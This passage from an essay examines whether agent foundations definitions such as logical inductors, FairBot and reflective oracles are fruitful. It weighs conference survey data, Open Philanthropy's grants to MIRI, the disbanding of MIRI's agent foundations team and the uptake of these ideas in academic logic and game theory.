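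They also disagreed about what the lack of discussion meant. The reader conceded that very few people in the community had the background to follow the paper, but was confident that enough qualified people had seen it that a result as strong as the author claimed would have made an impact. If so, the lack of discussion is some evidence against the theorem's importance. But a score of 22 doesn't show how many voters understood the proof, or how many qualified people read it and were unimpressed. The same score could come from a dozen experts who found a flaw or from readers who only liked the summary. Neglect on a forum is about as hard to interpret as neglect by academics, and a definition's popularity there is a poor substitute for either group's judgement.

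### Safety papers at machine learning conferences

The closest thing to a successor to Riedel and Deibel's database is a 2026 survey of the three main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It covers all 55,794 papers they accepted from 2019 to 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. The survey used a language model to identify papers about AI safety, in the sense of advanced or misaligned systems, from their titles and abstracts. It classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety papers. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

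Only 27 of the safety papers were about agent foundations, compared with 657 about interpretability, which studies what happens inside trained models. The 27 are 1.2% of the safety papers and about one in 2,000 of all accepted papers. If the model had wrongly put even one in 10,000 of the other papers under agent foundations, five or six of the 27 would not belong there. The survey's data are public, so someone could check for such errors by reading the 27 papers, but finding papers that the model had wrongly left out would be much harder.

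The survey improves on the older database by starting from every paper the conferences accepted, whoever wrote it. It then searches the full text of the safety papers for ties to safety organisations, training programmes and funders. About 600 of roughly 2,300 had such a tie. The proportion fell from five out of nine in 2019 to 150 out of 954 in 2026, so most of the recent growth has come from people with no recorded connection to the older safety organisations. The most common philanthropic funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which was acknowledged in 120 papers, compared with ten for the next most common.

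These figures understate the ties, because the survey covered only a fixed list of organisations and could miss acknowledgements deep in an appendix. It also didn't cover co-authorship or forum membership. Some of the apparently unconnected authors would therefore count as insiders to a particular definition.

The survey does not directly measure uptake, because it sorts papers by subject and does not trace their citations. The 27 papers could include some that use none of the five definitions and leave out a reinforcement learning paper that uses a reflective oracle in its main proof. The survey proposes studying citations next, including whether papers from safety organisations cite independent ones. It also notes that conference proceedings leave out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, which are a large part of safety research. The low number for agent foundations partly reflects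 where its researchers publish. Still, the survey shows that there are now many safety researchers who could use these definitions and have no obvious ties to the people who wrote them. In 2019, there were hardly any such researchers at these conferences.

### A journal for alignment research

A new journal may eventually make the record easier to use. Riedel and his fellow managing editor Dan MacKinlay said in their first announcement of *An Alignment Journal* that it would offer citations, archival records and stable indexing, which online forums generally lack. Its initial focus will be conceptual and theoretical research, so agent foundations should fit. The editors have begun soliciting selected papers.

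Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues set out the journal's planned policies in a later post. Reviewers will be anonymous and their discussion confidential while they consider a paper. If the journal accepts it, the reviewers' names will normally become public. Riedel and colleagues decided against fully open review because they thought it would make reviewers less honest and the discussion more combative. Reviewers will probably receive about $500 to $2,000 for each paper.

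The reviewer abstract is the most useful feature for studying definitions. One reviewer of each accepted paper will write a short public assessment of its strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. Readers could learn from a good abstract whether the main theorem depends on someone else's definition or the paper only mentions it. The editors also want reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, and will usually invite at most one of the people an author suggests. An assessment by a logician who has never worked with the authors would be some of the best evidence available, even if she never uses the definition.

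Under the plan, only accepted papers will have reviewer abstracts, and authors who cannot get an abstract changed may withdraw their paper, in which case nothing appears. The harshest assessments will therefore stay private. Philosophical work may also be harder to get accepted. In a discussion of the journal's scope, Riedel worried that "even a slight perception of softness" could hurt it at the start. The journal could therefore end up favouring definitions that come with theorems, such as logical inductors, over ones like corrigibility.

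The journal will also complicate comparisons over time. Its papers will have DOIs, so indexes will pick up citations that they would have missed in forum posts. Suppose a group moves eight of the ten works it writes each year about its own definition from the Alignment Forum to the journal. The definition's indexed citations will rise by up to eight a year, even though the same people are doing the same work. Anyone who compares citation counts from before and after the journal's launch will need to check how much of any increase comes from new users rather than existing users who changed venue.

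## Funding as a cause of continued use

A researcher who draws a salary for studying logical inductors will probably write papers about them. Each paper counts as uptake, even if nobody would have written it without the salary. A good definition may attract money, the money pays for papers, and readers take the papers as proof that the definition is good. They may be right, since funders respond to quality, but the papers add little evidence beyond the funder's judgement.

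Suppose a funder backs 60% of fruitful definitions and 30% of others. A group with a grant has a 90% chance of writing twenty papers about its definition in five years, whether or not the definition is fruitful, because that is what the grant is for. Without a grant, the chance is 10% if the definition is fruitful and 2% if it is not. The grant doubles the odds that the definition is fruitful. Someone who knows about the grant learns nothing more from the twenty papers, because the papers' likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1. But twenty papers written without a grant multiply the odds by 5.

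The reasoning can also become circular. If the funder treats the twenty papers as a success and renews the grant, the renewal looks like a second judgement in the definition's favour, but it only reflects output that the first grant paid for.

How strongly a grant indicates quality depends on why the funder made it. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, published its reasons for several grants to MIRI and was unusually frank about the first.

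### The 2016 review

In 2016, Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Its staff found MIRI's research hard to judge, partly because the work did not always fit an academic subfield and few people had the background to assess it. They arranged a review of five agent foundations results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered noteworthy. Four were about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that are too hard to check, and one was about systems that reason about computations like their own.

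Open Philanthropy asked for a selection of work that favoured newer staff, to see what an additional employee might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors. MIRI offered a paper based on reflective oracles, but Open Philanthropy decided not to review it. FairBot was too old to qualify. Logical induction was included, but only as an unpublished result.

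Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisors. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. None of these eight saw the result on logical induction, because MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. MIRI presented it to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the Open Philanthropy officer responsible for AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

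Reviewers generally found the work nontrivial but unimpressive, although one thought few computer scientists could have written the paper on self-referential reasoning. The advisors' discussion suggested that the work was about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisors also doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for making AI safer, and they strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if very powerful AI arrived through deep learning within twenty years. But Open Philanthropy called its conclusion about the agenda's potential particularly tentative, and some advisors thought versions of the research could be very valuable.

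Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the four advisors. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problems better because he had thought about them longest. But he had also written a paper on reflective oracles with two MIRI researchers, so his optimism could equally reflect his ties to the group. One such advisor is too few to separate the two explanations.

MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had far more time for discussion. Its director gave one of the papers on probability an 8% chance of a good outside review and another a 20% chance. If he was right, the bad reviews were very weak evidence about whether MIRI had made progress. If, for example, the chance of a good review was 8% with progress and 4% without it, a bad review would multiply the odds of progress by 0.92/0.96, or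 about 0.96.

But a group with weak results might make the same prediction. One forum critic thought weak research explained the verdict better than poor communication, because Dewey had worked with MIRI before and was still unconvinced after all those hours. Open Philanthropy knew about the prediction but saw no better way to assess MIRI's progress, beyond the long conversations it was already having.

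MIRI's director later said that the proofs in the two papers were fairly easy, and that one had taken less than a week. He thought the hard part was noticing that two natural ways of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements each prevented the other from working. That insight helped lead to logical induction. Spivak's remark about Stokes' theorem partly supports him. Proofs can become easy once someone has found the right definitions, so an easy proof is poor evidence against a definition. This does not answer the advisors' other doubt, about whether the problems were worth solving.

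Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research. The funder's staff were unsure of their assessment, wanted more people and a wider range of approaches in AI safety, and hoped that a newer MIRI agenda on machine learning would go better. They also wanted to recognise MIRI's early role in drawing attention to the problem of giving AI systems the right values, and to compensate MIRI's staff for time spent on the review. They thought any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible.

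Hardly any of these reasons depended on MIRI's definitions being good. The grant therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of fruitfulness, and papers that exist only because of it add little further evidence.

### From one good review to $14.6 million

A year later, Open Philanthropy increased its support sooner than it had expected. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the decision largely to a very positive review of logical induction by one researcher with an outstanding reputation in machine learning and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of similar standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had since made more grants in the area.

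Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) and its similar page for 2020 describe two later grants. A committee on support for effective altruism set both amounts by combining its members' judgements. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.

| Year | General support for MIRI | Period | Main reason for the amount |
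|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Uncertainty about the review, and contributions other than the reviewed research |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | One very positive review of logical induction |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Combined judgements of a committee |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Combined judgements of the same committee |

These grants total about $14.6 million. Only the 2017 decision clearly responded to the quality of a definition. For the 2019 and 2020 grants, Open Philanthropy reported no new review of the research and said its view of the basic arguments for and against was much the same as before.

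The value of the single review depends on how many people Open Philanthropy asked. Suppose a leading researcher has a 30% chance of being very positive about a fruitful definition and a 5% chance of being very positive about any other. If Open Philanthropy asked one person and got a very positive review, the odds that the definition is fruitful rise by a factor of 6. If it asked ten people independently and only one was very positive, the ten opinions together multiply those odds by about 0.4, which counts against the definition. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it asked. The eight academics from 2016 should not be counted, because they had read other papers.

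Open Philanthropy remained sceptical that MIRI's research was valuable even after the good review, because of the balance of its advisors' opinions. It had become more confident only that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. A funder who reasons this way can support a definition it expects to fail, if success would matter enough. This is a sensible way to give money, but it makes the grants weak evidence that the definition is fruitful.

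The review still influenced people who had not read it. In 2016, the forum critic who had blamed weak research also bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of MIRI would not be more favourable. He lost, paid MIRI at the winner's request, and wrote that MIRI was doing better than he had thought. He may well have been right to change his mind, but counting his new opinion alongside the expert's would mean counting the same review twice, as in the information cascades Coady describes.

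MIRI also came to depend more on a single funder, Open Philanthropy. In 2016, MIRI expected to raise $1.6 to $2 million from other sources, so Open Philanthropy's $500,000 would have been 20% to 24% of its income. The 2017 grant was meant to bring that share to about half. *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (MIRI, 2017) discusses finding enough other support to keep it from going higher. MIRI (2020) announced that the latest grant and the rest of the 2019 money came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its predicted budgets. About $1.46 million of the new grant depended on a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of a cryptocurrency trading platform. MIRI later added that Open Philanthropy had decided not to go ahead with the partnership.

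The $14.6 million in grants was for general support, not specifically for MIRI's papers on agent foundations. MIRI has described its primary focus from 2017 to 2020 as engineering-heavy research, so logical induction helped to win a grant at about the time MIRI was shifting its main effort to other work. Some staff continued with agent foundations, but the grant totals do not show what share of the money they received.

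### How funders judge quality

A few months after the 2017 grant, a philosopher of science argued on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*, that one anonymous reviewer's opinion was not enough to justify $3.75 million. The grant was more than double a starting grant from the European Research Council, worth about €1.5 million. The paper on logical induction had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and she found no journal articles by MIRI since 2015 and no conference papers from 2017. She wanted a panel of experts, open calls for proposals and more weight on applicants' publication records.

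Open Philanthropy replied by email that it had relied largely on the expert's reasoning but did not have permission to share that reasoning or the expert's name. MIRI did not answer her.

Her point about the panel was sound, and published reasons would have let others check the expert's judgement. Her evidence about publications was weaker because it left out the 2017 proceedings paper on logical induction, which has a different title and is easy to miss. The 2017 grant also covered three years, so the annual amount rose by a factor of 2.5, not more than 7 as she mentioned.

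In the discussion that followed, the philosopher wrote that a few papers in two or three years were not much for an effective research group. A commenter roughly compared this output with that of Norwegian computer scientists, who published about 0.5 to 1 paper per person per year. By that standard, MIRI did about as well in peer-reviewed technical work. Counting papers per person has one advantage over counting the total, because a grant that doubles the staff may double the total without changing the number per person. But neither count measures whether anyone needed the definitions in those papers.

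A donor who gave to MIRI in 2016 made the opposite complaint about that year's review. He agreed with some of Open Philanthropy's doubts but thought its assessment of MIRI's progress was quite unfair. He argued that stating a problem precisely can be an achievement even if the solution then turns out to be easy. He thought it plausible that MIRI's output matched that of some of the most talented doctoral students in mathematics at Oxford, and that the review's comparison with an unsupervised student suggested a much lower standard. He was also impressed by a paper the review had left out, which gave classical game theory a new foundation.

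This donor had read some of MIRI's work and spoken to its researchers over about three years, so his opinion is worth something. He also disclosed that he knew several of them personally. He gave partly because MIRI had recently missed a fundraising target while other approaches to AI safety were attracting more money. Such a donor gives more when others give less, so his donation may reflect how neglected the work was rather than how good it was.

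More recent criticism has focused on the grantmakers. In 2025, the former head of an AI policy group complained that AI safety funders judge most applications for policy work informally, without written criteria. He looked at the careers of AI safety grantmaking staff at five large funders and found none who had made grants at a philanthropy outside the effective altruism movement. He wanted funders to publish scoring systems, as many traditional foundations do. He also warned that grantmakers might favour researchers they got on well with.

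He had depended on donors in this field, and his complaints were about policy work, not mathematics. But unwritten criteria also make uptake harder to interpret. If a funder doesn't say what it rewards, readers can't tell whether it made a grant because of a theorem, a citation count or a friendship, and the grant's likelihood ratio would be different in each case.

Written criteria could create a different problem. *AFFINE a retrospective*, an account of a month-long seminar in 2026 by the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), complains that funding already favours work whose value is easy to demonstrate. Giving points for papers or citations would strengthen that tendency, and grants would pay for papers that then earned more grants. Funders could avoid this by instead giving points for an independent reader's account of what a definition helps to prove, though such reports cost more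 and, as the 2016 review showed, may be inconclusive.

A MIRI employee, giving his own opinion, has offered uptake as evidence of the organization's success. When someone on the forum asked which of MIRI's past projects had succeeded and how it could tell, he named the agent foundations team. He wrote that the team had produced a great deal of good research and that many of its ideas had become foundational to wider discussions of agency in AI. The claim may be true, but much of that discussion came from people whose salaries MIRI's donors also paid, so this uptake is weak support for giving MIRI more money.

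### When support for a group ends

One way to test whether funding causes continued use is to see what happens when support stops. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied an extreme case. They compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active with similar subfields whose leading scientists had survived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published less in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. These additional papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

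If collaborators had kept publishing only because the subfield's ideas were fruitful, the scientist's death should not have made much difference to them. Some of the earlier activity must have depended on the scientist, who had supplied ideas, contacts and often money. The newcomers' success also suggests that a strong central group can discourage other approaches. But these were subfields of the life sciences, where researchers from many related laboratories could move in. Agent foundations has few related groups, so its output might simply shrink if a central group disappeared.

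In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) found that it takes a large amount of funding to draw scientists even slightly away from their usual work. He based this estimate on data from the US National Institutes of Health, which sometimes invite applications on particular topics.

This finding implies that a modest grant is unlikely to persuade a logician or an economist to take up reflective oracles, so money for agent foundations will mostly support people who already work on it. Those people will also find it hard to leave the field. Someone who has spent eight years learning to prove theorems about logical inductors may continue with them because anything else would mean starting again. Continued use of a definition after a grant ends is therefore partly inertia, at least for the first few years.

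### The end of MIRI's team

In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky originally sponsored the team within MIRI, but as AI improved rapidly, they increasingly doubted that the team's work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus, or keeping it as a separate group with its own restricted funds, but decided against both.

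Lack of money does not seem to have been the main cause. MIRI (2024) reported that it had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019 because it had received major support in 2020 and 2021 and had scaled back its plans for alignment research. The institute had moved its main effort to policy and public communication.

This was close to a natural experiment, because the team lost its institutional support for reasons mostly unrelated to any particular definition. But those reasons were not entirely unrelated to the definitions. A MIRI employee commented that the leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, though he was glad the work existed.

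Soares had co-written the logical induction paper, so he also knew well the work he lost confidence in. His loss of confidence counts only a little against the definitions, because someone who expects a catastrophe in ten years has no use for a definition that takes thirty to produce results, even a fruitful one. If MIRI's leaders had an 80% chance of ending the team when its definitions were fruitful and a 90% chance when they were not, then learning that they ended it multiplies the odds that the definitions were fruitful by about 0.89. Open Philanthropy's advisors had made a similar point about timing eight years earlier.

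About a month later, Abram Demski, another member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had no funding yet and had opened a Patreon page for regular donations from readers. He expected to continue working mainly on agent foundations, as several people inside and outside MIRI had advised. His main programme was "tiling agents", which asks when an agent that can modify itself will preserve certain properties, such as those that make it safe. The post shows that he planned to continue a research programme, but not which older definitions he still needed. A commenter suggested "Logical inductor" as a name for one of the donation levels, which counts at most as a mention of the term.

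By 2025, some of the money had returned through a different route. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks a panel of evaluators to recommend grants, mainly for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Four of the recommendations in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) went to programmes in or close to agent foundations:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
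| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 |
| AFFINE, technical research | $165,000 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | $140,000 |
| AFFINE, algorithm design | $79,000 |
| Total | $977,000 |

The total was less than 3% of the $34.33 million the fund recommended that year. AFFINE had applied to the fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. In a comment on the newsletter that MIRI (2024) posted to LessWrong, someone involved in AFFINE described the resulting sums as relatively small and said people still seemed likely to apply for money separately.

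A small amount of funding can sustain a small literature. A commenter on Demski's post treated $10,000 a month as a full salary for an alignment researcher. At that rate, $977,000 would pay about eight people for a year. If they published at the rate of the Norwegian computer scientists, they would write four to eight papers a year, or 20 to 40 in five years. They could therefore produce a visible body of new work whether or not anybody else wanted the definitions.

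The new money was also not independent of MIRI. Half of the Eisenstat grant was to go through the institute, and Soares and Malo Bourgon, another MIRI leader, were two of the six evaluators in the fund's main track. That does not make the recommendations improper, and there is no sign in the figures that the two favored their friends. The main track recommended $341,000 for the four grants, less than the $427,000 recommended by the three evaluators in a track concerned with freedom. It also recommended only $46,000 for MIRI, out of a total of about $1.6 million. But the evaluators already knew agent foundations, as did Tallinn, who has supported AI safety for many years.

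The wider field offers few alternatives. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a regularly updated table on the same forum, lists $400 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, compared with $60 million from the next largest funder, $35 million from SFF and $3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Applying the formula for the effective number of groups to all the listed amounts gives an effective number of funders of about 1.8. These sums cover all of AI safety, and agent foundations received only a small part of them.

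### What survival would show

Suppose a former member of the team has no grant for agent foundations. She has a 30% chance of still using a definition two years later if it is fruitful and a 10% chance if it is not. If she continues, that triples the odds that the definition is fruitful. If five people in her position continue independently, the odds rise by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. Now suppose that a funder pays all five to continue, which raises each person's chance of continuing to 95% if the definition is fruitful and 90% if it is not. Their continued use then multiplies the odds by only about 1.3, although they may write more papers than before.

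The funder's choice of whom to support makes the problem worse. People who still believe in a definition are the most likely to apply for money to study it, and evaluators who share that belief are the most likely to approve their applications. Someone who checks on the team two years later will find its most committed members still at work, because those who concluded that the definition was not fruitful will have moved to other jobs.

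If nobody continues using the definitions, that is also hard to interpret, because most people stop doing unpaid mathematics when they need to earn a living, however good the definitions are. With the same figures, one unpaid researcher stopping multiplies the odds that the definitions are fruitful by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

An early count of papers could also make the definitions look more durable than they are, because papers from 2024 and 2025 may report work that MIRI had already paid for. Continuing without much support may also be getting easier. The AFFINE retrospective quotes Demski as finding that a recent version of the AI model Claude lets him "just keep going" in a way he could not before. If AI systems make proofs easier, people need less conviction to keep working on a definition, and their persistence becomes weaker evidence that the definition is fruitful.

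Funding can create new users as well as keep old ones. The organisers of the 2026 AFFINE seminar set a minimum of $179,520 in their crowdfunding appeal on Manifund, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*. Thirty people attended, and Demski was one of the mentors. Manifund's *AFFINE event prep* then sought money to prepare for another seminar and a fellowship. If one of the thirty attendees later writes a paper that uses logical inductors, it may have no co-authorship link to the people who defined them. A citation index would then count the paper as outside uptake, even though its author learned the subject at an event that allied donors funded.

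Some former team members may take jobs in unrelated areas, such as software verification or economics, where nobody pays them to use their old definitions. If one of them solves a problem for a new employer and the solution requires a logical inductor, allied funding cannot explain that use of the definition, though familiarity may still explain why she thought of it first. If her new colleagues had no earlier experience with the definition and keep using it after she leaves, familiarity cannot explain why they do.

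## Uptake in academic logic and game theory

Long before MIRI existed, logicians were assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, and game theorists were studying players who can read each other's programs and players who form beliefs about each other's beliefs. If logical inductors, FairBot and reflective oracles are fruitful, these academics should find them easier to use than most outsiders would.

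### Logical induction and inductive logic

Garrabrant and colleagues treat each mathematical sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, the reasoner posts prices at which anyone can buy or sell, and a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of 50%. A separate process slowly proves theorems. A trader is any strategy that a computer can run in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

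Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, illustrates this with very distant digits of π. Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing shares in sentences such as "this digit is 7" at 20 cents, although only about a tenth of the sentences are true. A trader could sell these shares repeatedly, never staking more than she could afford to lose, and gain about 10 cents per share on average. A logical inductor's prices must therefore approach 10 cents, even if nobody has computed the digits.

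One of Yuan's readers explained how to build a logical inductor. The builder combines all the polynomial-time traders into one weighted super-trader. Each trader's orders must change continuously with prices, so no trader may switch abruptly from buying to selling when a price crosses a threshold such as 60 cents. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a classic result about continuous functions, then guarantees that there are prices at which the super-trader would buy and sell nothing. If the reasoner posts those prices every day, neither the super-trader nor any trader inside it can make unlimited profits.

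The philosopher David Corfield, who had written a book chapter on degrees of belief in mathematics, replied that the paper seemed to offer little on the question that interested him most, which was what gives a mathematician good reason to believe a conjecture. He thought the answer was mostly analogy. Euler, for instance, treated (sin *x*)/*x* as if it were a polynomial and so found the sum of the reciprocals of the square numbers, long before anyone could justify the step. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the paper, answered that a logical inductor does learn some analogies. If a program can quickly list two series of hard sentences that are usually true or false together, the prices in one series will come to reflect the prices in the other. Another participant, Mike Shulman, found this interesting but doubted that many real analogies come in that form. Corfield and Shulman had no obvious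 stake in the definition and took it seriously, but nobody in the discussion used logical induction to prove anything.

Inductive logic assigns probabilities to sentences of a formal language. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) starts from two conditions that the philosopher Hilary Putnam set. The language must be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, so it should include arithmetic. The probabilities must also be accessible to a reasoner, which ideally means that a program can compute them.

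The two conditions conflict. In a framework that Gaifman and Snir published in 1982, every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. A formula of arithmetic that defined such probabilities would also define arithmetical truth, and Tarski proved that no such formula exists. Mercier and colleagues therefore ask for less:

- A sentence has probability 1 if Peano arithmetic, the standard system of axioms for whole numbers, proves it.
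- If Peano arithmetic proves that two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that at least one is true is the sum of their probabilities.

They show that some probabilities meeting these conditions are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that approach the right value, although nobody can tell at any stage how close the latest estimate is. No probabilities meeting the conditions are fully computable. Mercier and colleagues consider limit-computable probabilities no more useful to finite reasoners than probabilities that cannot be defined in arithmetic.

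Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the conflict by not requiring every theorem to have probability 1 from the start. A theorem's price can stay below $1 for a while, so a program can compute each day's prices exactly. A trader could profit from any lasting violation of the two conditions above, so the prices meet both in the limit. But nobody can compute how close the prices are to that limit, because the limit would then be computable. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, so the criterion guarantees nothing about the first million days. Someone who shares Putnam's aims could call logical induction the best available answer, or object that it replaces the probabilities he wanted with temporary prices.

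Mercier and colleagues construct their limit-computable probabilities from an observation that the logician Solomon Feferman made in 1960, and they do not need a logical inductor to do it. They write that the literature still has no fully satisfying framework for studying computable probabilities over arithmetic. At least some academic logicians are therefore working on nearly the same problem without this definition, which is good evidence that the problem matters outside agent foundations. Their not using the definition counts slightly against it, though less than if they had wanted changing prices and still chosen something else.

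Other writers have been more enthusiastic about logical induction, but mention it without relying on it. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel of the logical uncertainty literature" and restates it formally. But the paper presents its own problem, how to bet on claims that nobody could ever settle, as neither containing logical uncertainty nor falling under it.

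### FairBot and program equilibrium

Game theorists had the idea behind FairBot well before 2014. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) lists papers by McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988) on players that are computer programs. Moshe Tennenholtz later introduced program equilibrium, a pair of programs in which neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

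The simplest example is CliqueBot, which cooperates only if its opponent's source code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and if a player replaces one of them with a different program, the other defects. But as Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety*, CliqueBot also defects against a program that behaves exactly as it does but is formatted differently.

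FairBot does not have this problem. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Barász, Paul Christiano and four others, defines it as the program that cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and betrays the opponent otherwise. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. The way out is a theorem that Martin Löb proved in the 1950s. Write □*φ* for the sentence of arithmetic which expresses that Peano arithmetic proves *φ*. Löb's theorem is:

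If Peano arithmetic proves □*φ* → *φ*, then it proves *φ*.

Let *φ* be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of *φ* exists, each FairBot will find a proof that its opponent cooperates, and so will cooperate. Peano arithmetic can verify this reasoning about the two programs, so it proves □*φ* → *φ*. By Löb's theorem it then proves *φ*, and the FairBots find the proof and cooperate. The argument also works for FairBots written in different programming languages, and for some that search for proofs in different formal systems. A FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that Peano arithmetic proves only truths about what the programs do.

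This FairBot is impractical because its search through all possible proofs may never end. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Andrew Critch, considers a version that searches only proofs up to some length *k*. Critch proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem which implies that two such programs cooperate once *k* is large enough. One might instead expect that, if *k* is 10¹⁰⁰, each program would search up to the limit without finding a proof and then betray the other.

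The bounded theorem is about proofs and does not mention FairBot, but nobody could state its consequence for cooperation without a FairBot-like program, so the paper clearly uses the definition. Critch was an insider, having been a MIRI researcher when he co-wrote the logical induction paper. But the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, an established academic journal, published a version of the bounded theorem paper in 2019. Its referees must have thought the theorem correct and interesting enough for logicians, which is a better sign than another technical report would be. Critch later collected open problems in the area with Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell.

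Levine describes work by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer that gets cooperation without Löb's theorem, using programs that simulate their opponents. Suppose each program cooperates 5% of the time without simulating anything, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. When two of them meet, the chain of simulations involves 20 programs on average before one cooperates without simulating. Every program in the chain copies that choice, so both players cooperate. A program that always betrays can exploit this design 5% of the time, but it could not exploit FairBot. Cooper and colleagues characterise the equilibria that simulating programs can reach, and supporters consider the approach more robust than proof search and easier to understand. Such work continues Tennenholtz's programme and may discuss FairBot only as an alternative.

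FairBot has had at least two other kinds of technical uptake. Duclaux and co-authors formalised games between proof-searching programs in Lean 4, a version of the proof-checking language described earlier, and built an automated pipeline that writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a paper on training groups of AI agents, derives the FairBot result again in an appendix and presents it as a program equilibrium. Both projects need the definition, but checking or repeating a known theorem adds less than proving a new one. Most of the work that needs FairBot proves results about FairBot and its variants, and almost any well-formed definition can attract that kind of use.

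The research community borrowed more from academia than academia borrowed from it. Barász and co-authors used the academic concept of program equilibrium for their own purposes, so their paper counts as outside uptake of Tennenholtz's definition. Game theorists already wanted programs that cooperate without having identical code. FairBot was a surprising example, but game theorists can now also build such programs using simulation.

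### Reflective oracles and the grain of truth problem

Game theory usually describes players separately from the rest of the game, without saying what kind of physical process a player is. If players are ordinary programs that can perfectly predict each other, contradictions follow. In Matching Pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If both programs are deterministic and each knows what the other will do, the loser always has a reason to switch.

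Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid this by giving programs access to an oracle *O*. A program can ask whether a program *M*, which may use the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. If *M* always outputs 0 or 1, the oracle is reflective when

- *O*(*M*, *p*) = 1 if the probability is greater than *p*,
- *O*(*M*, *p*) = 0 if it is less than *p*, and
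- *O*(*M*, *p*) is 0 or 1, possibly at random, if it equals *p*.

The oracle avoids paradox by randomizing some of its answers. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than ½, and then do the opposite of the answer. Either definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers 1 half the time, the program also outputs 1 half the time, which satisfies the oracle's conditions. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can do this consistently for all programs.

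An agent can use the oracle to make decisions. Suppose its two actions, 0 and 1, have expected utilities *u*(0) and *u*(1) between 0 and 1. The agent considers a program *E* that outputs 1 with probability

(*u*(1) − *u*(0) + 1)/2.

This is more than ½ exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent asks for *O*(*E*, ½) and takes whichever action the oracle returns. In Matching Pennies, let the first player show heads with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, and let heads be action 1. The formula gives *q* for the first player and 1 − *p* for the second. If *q* were above ½, the first player would always show heads, so the second would always show tails and *q* would be 0. Similar contradictions rule out everything except *p* = *q* = ½, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that such players always play a Nash equilibrium,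 and that some reflective oracle leads to each Nash equilibrium.

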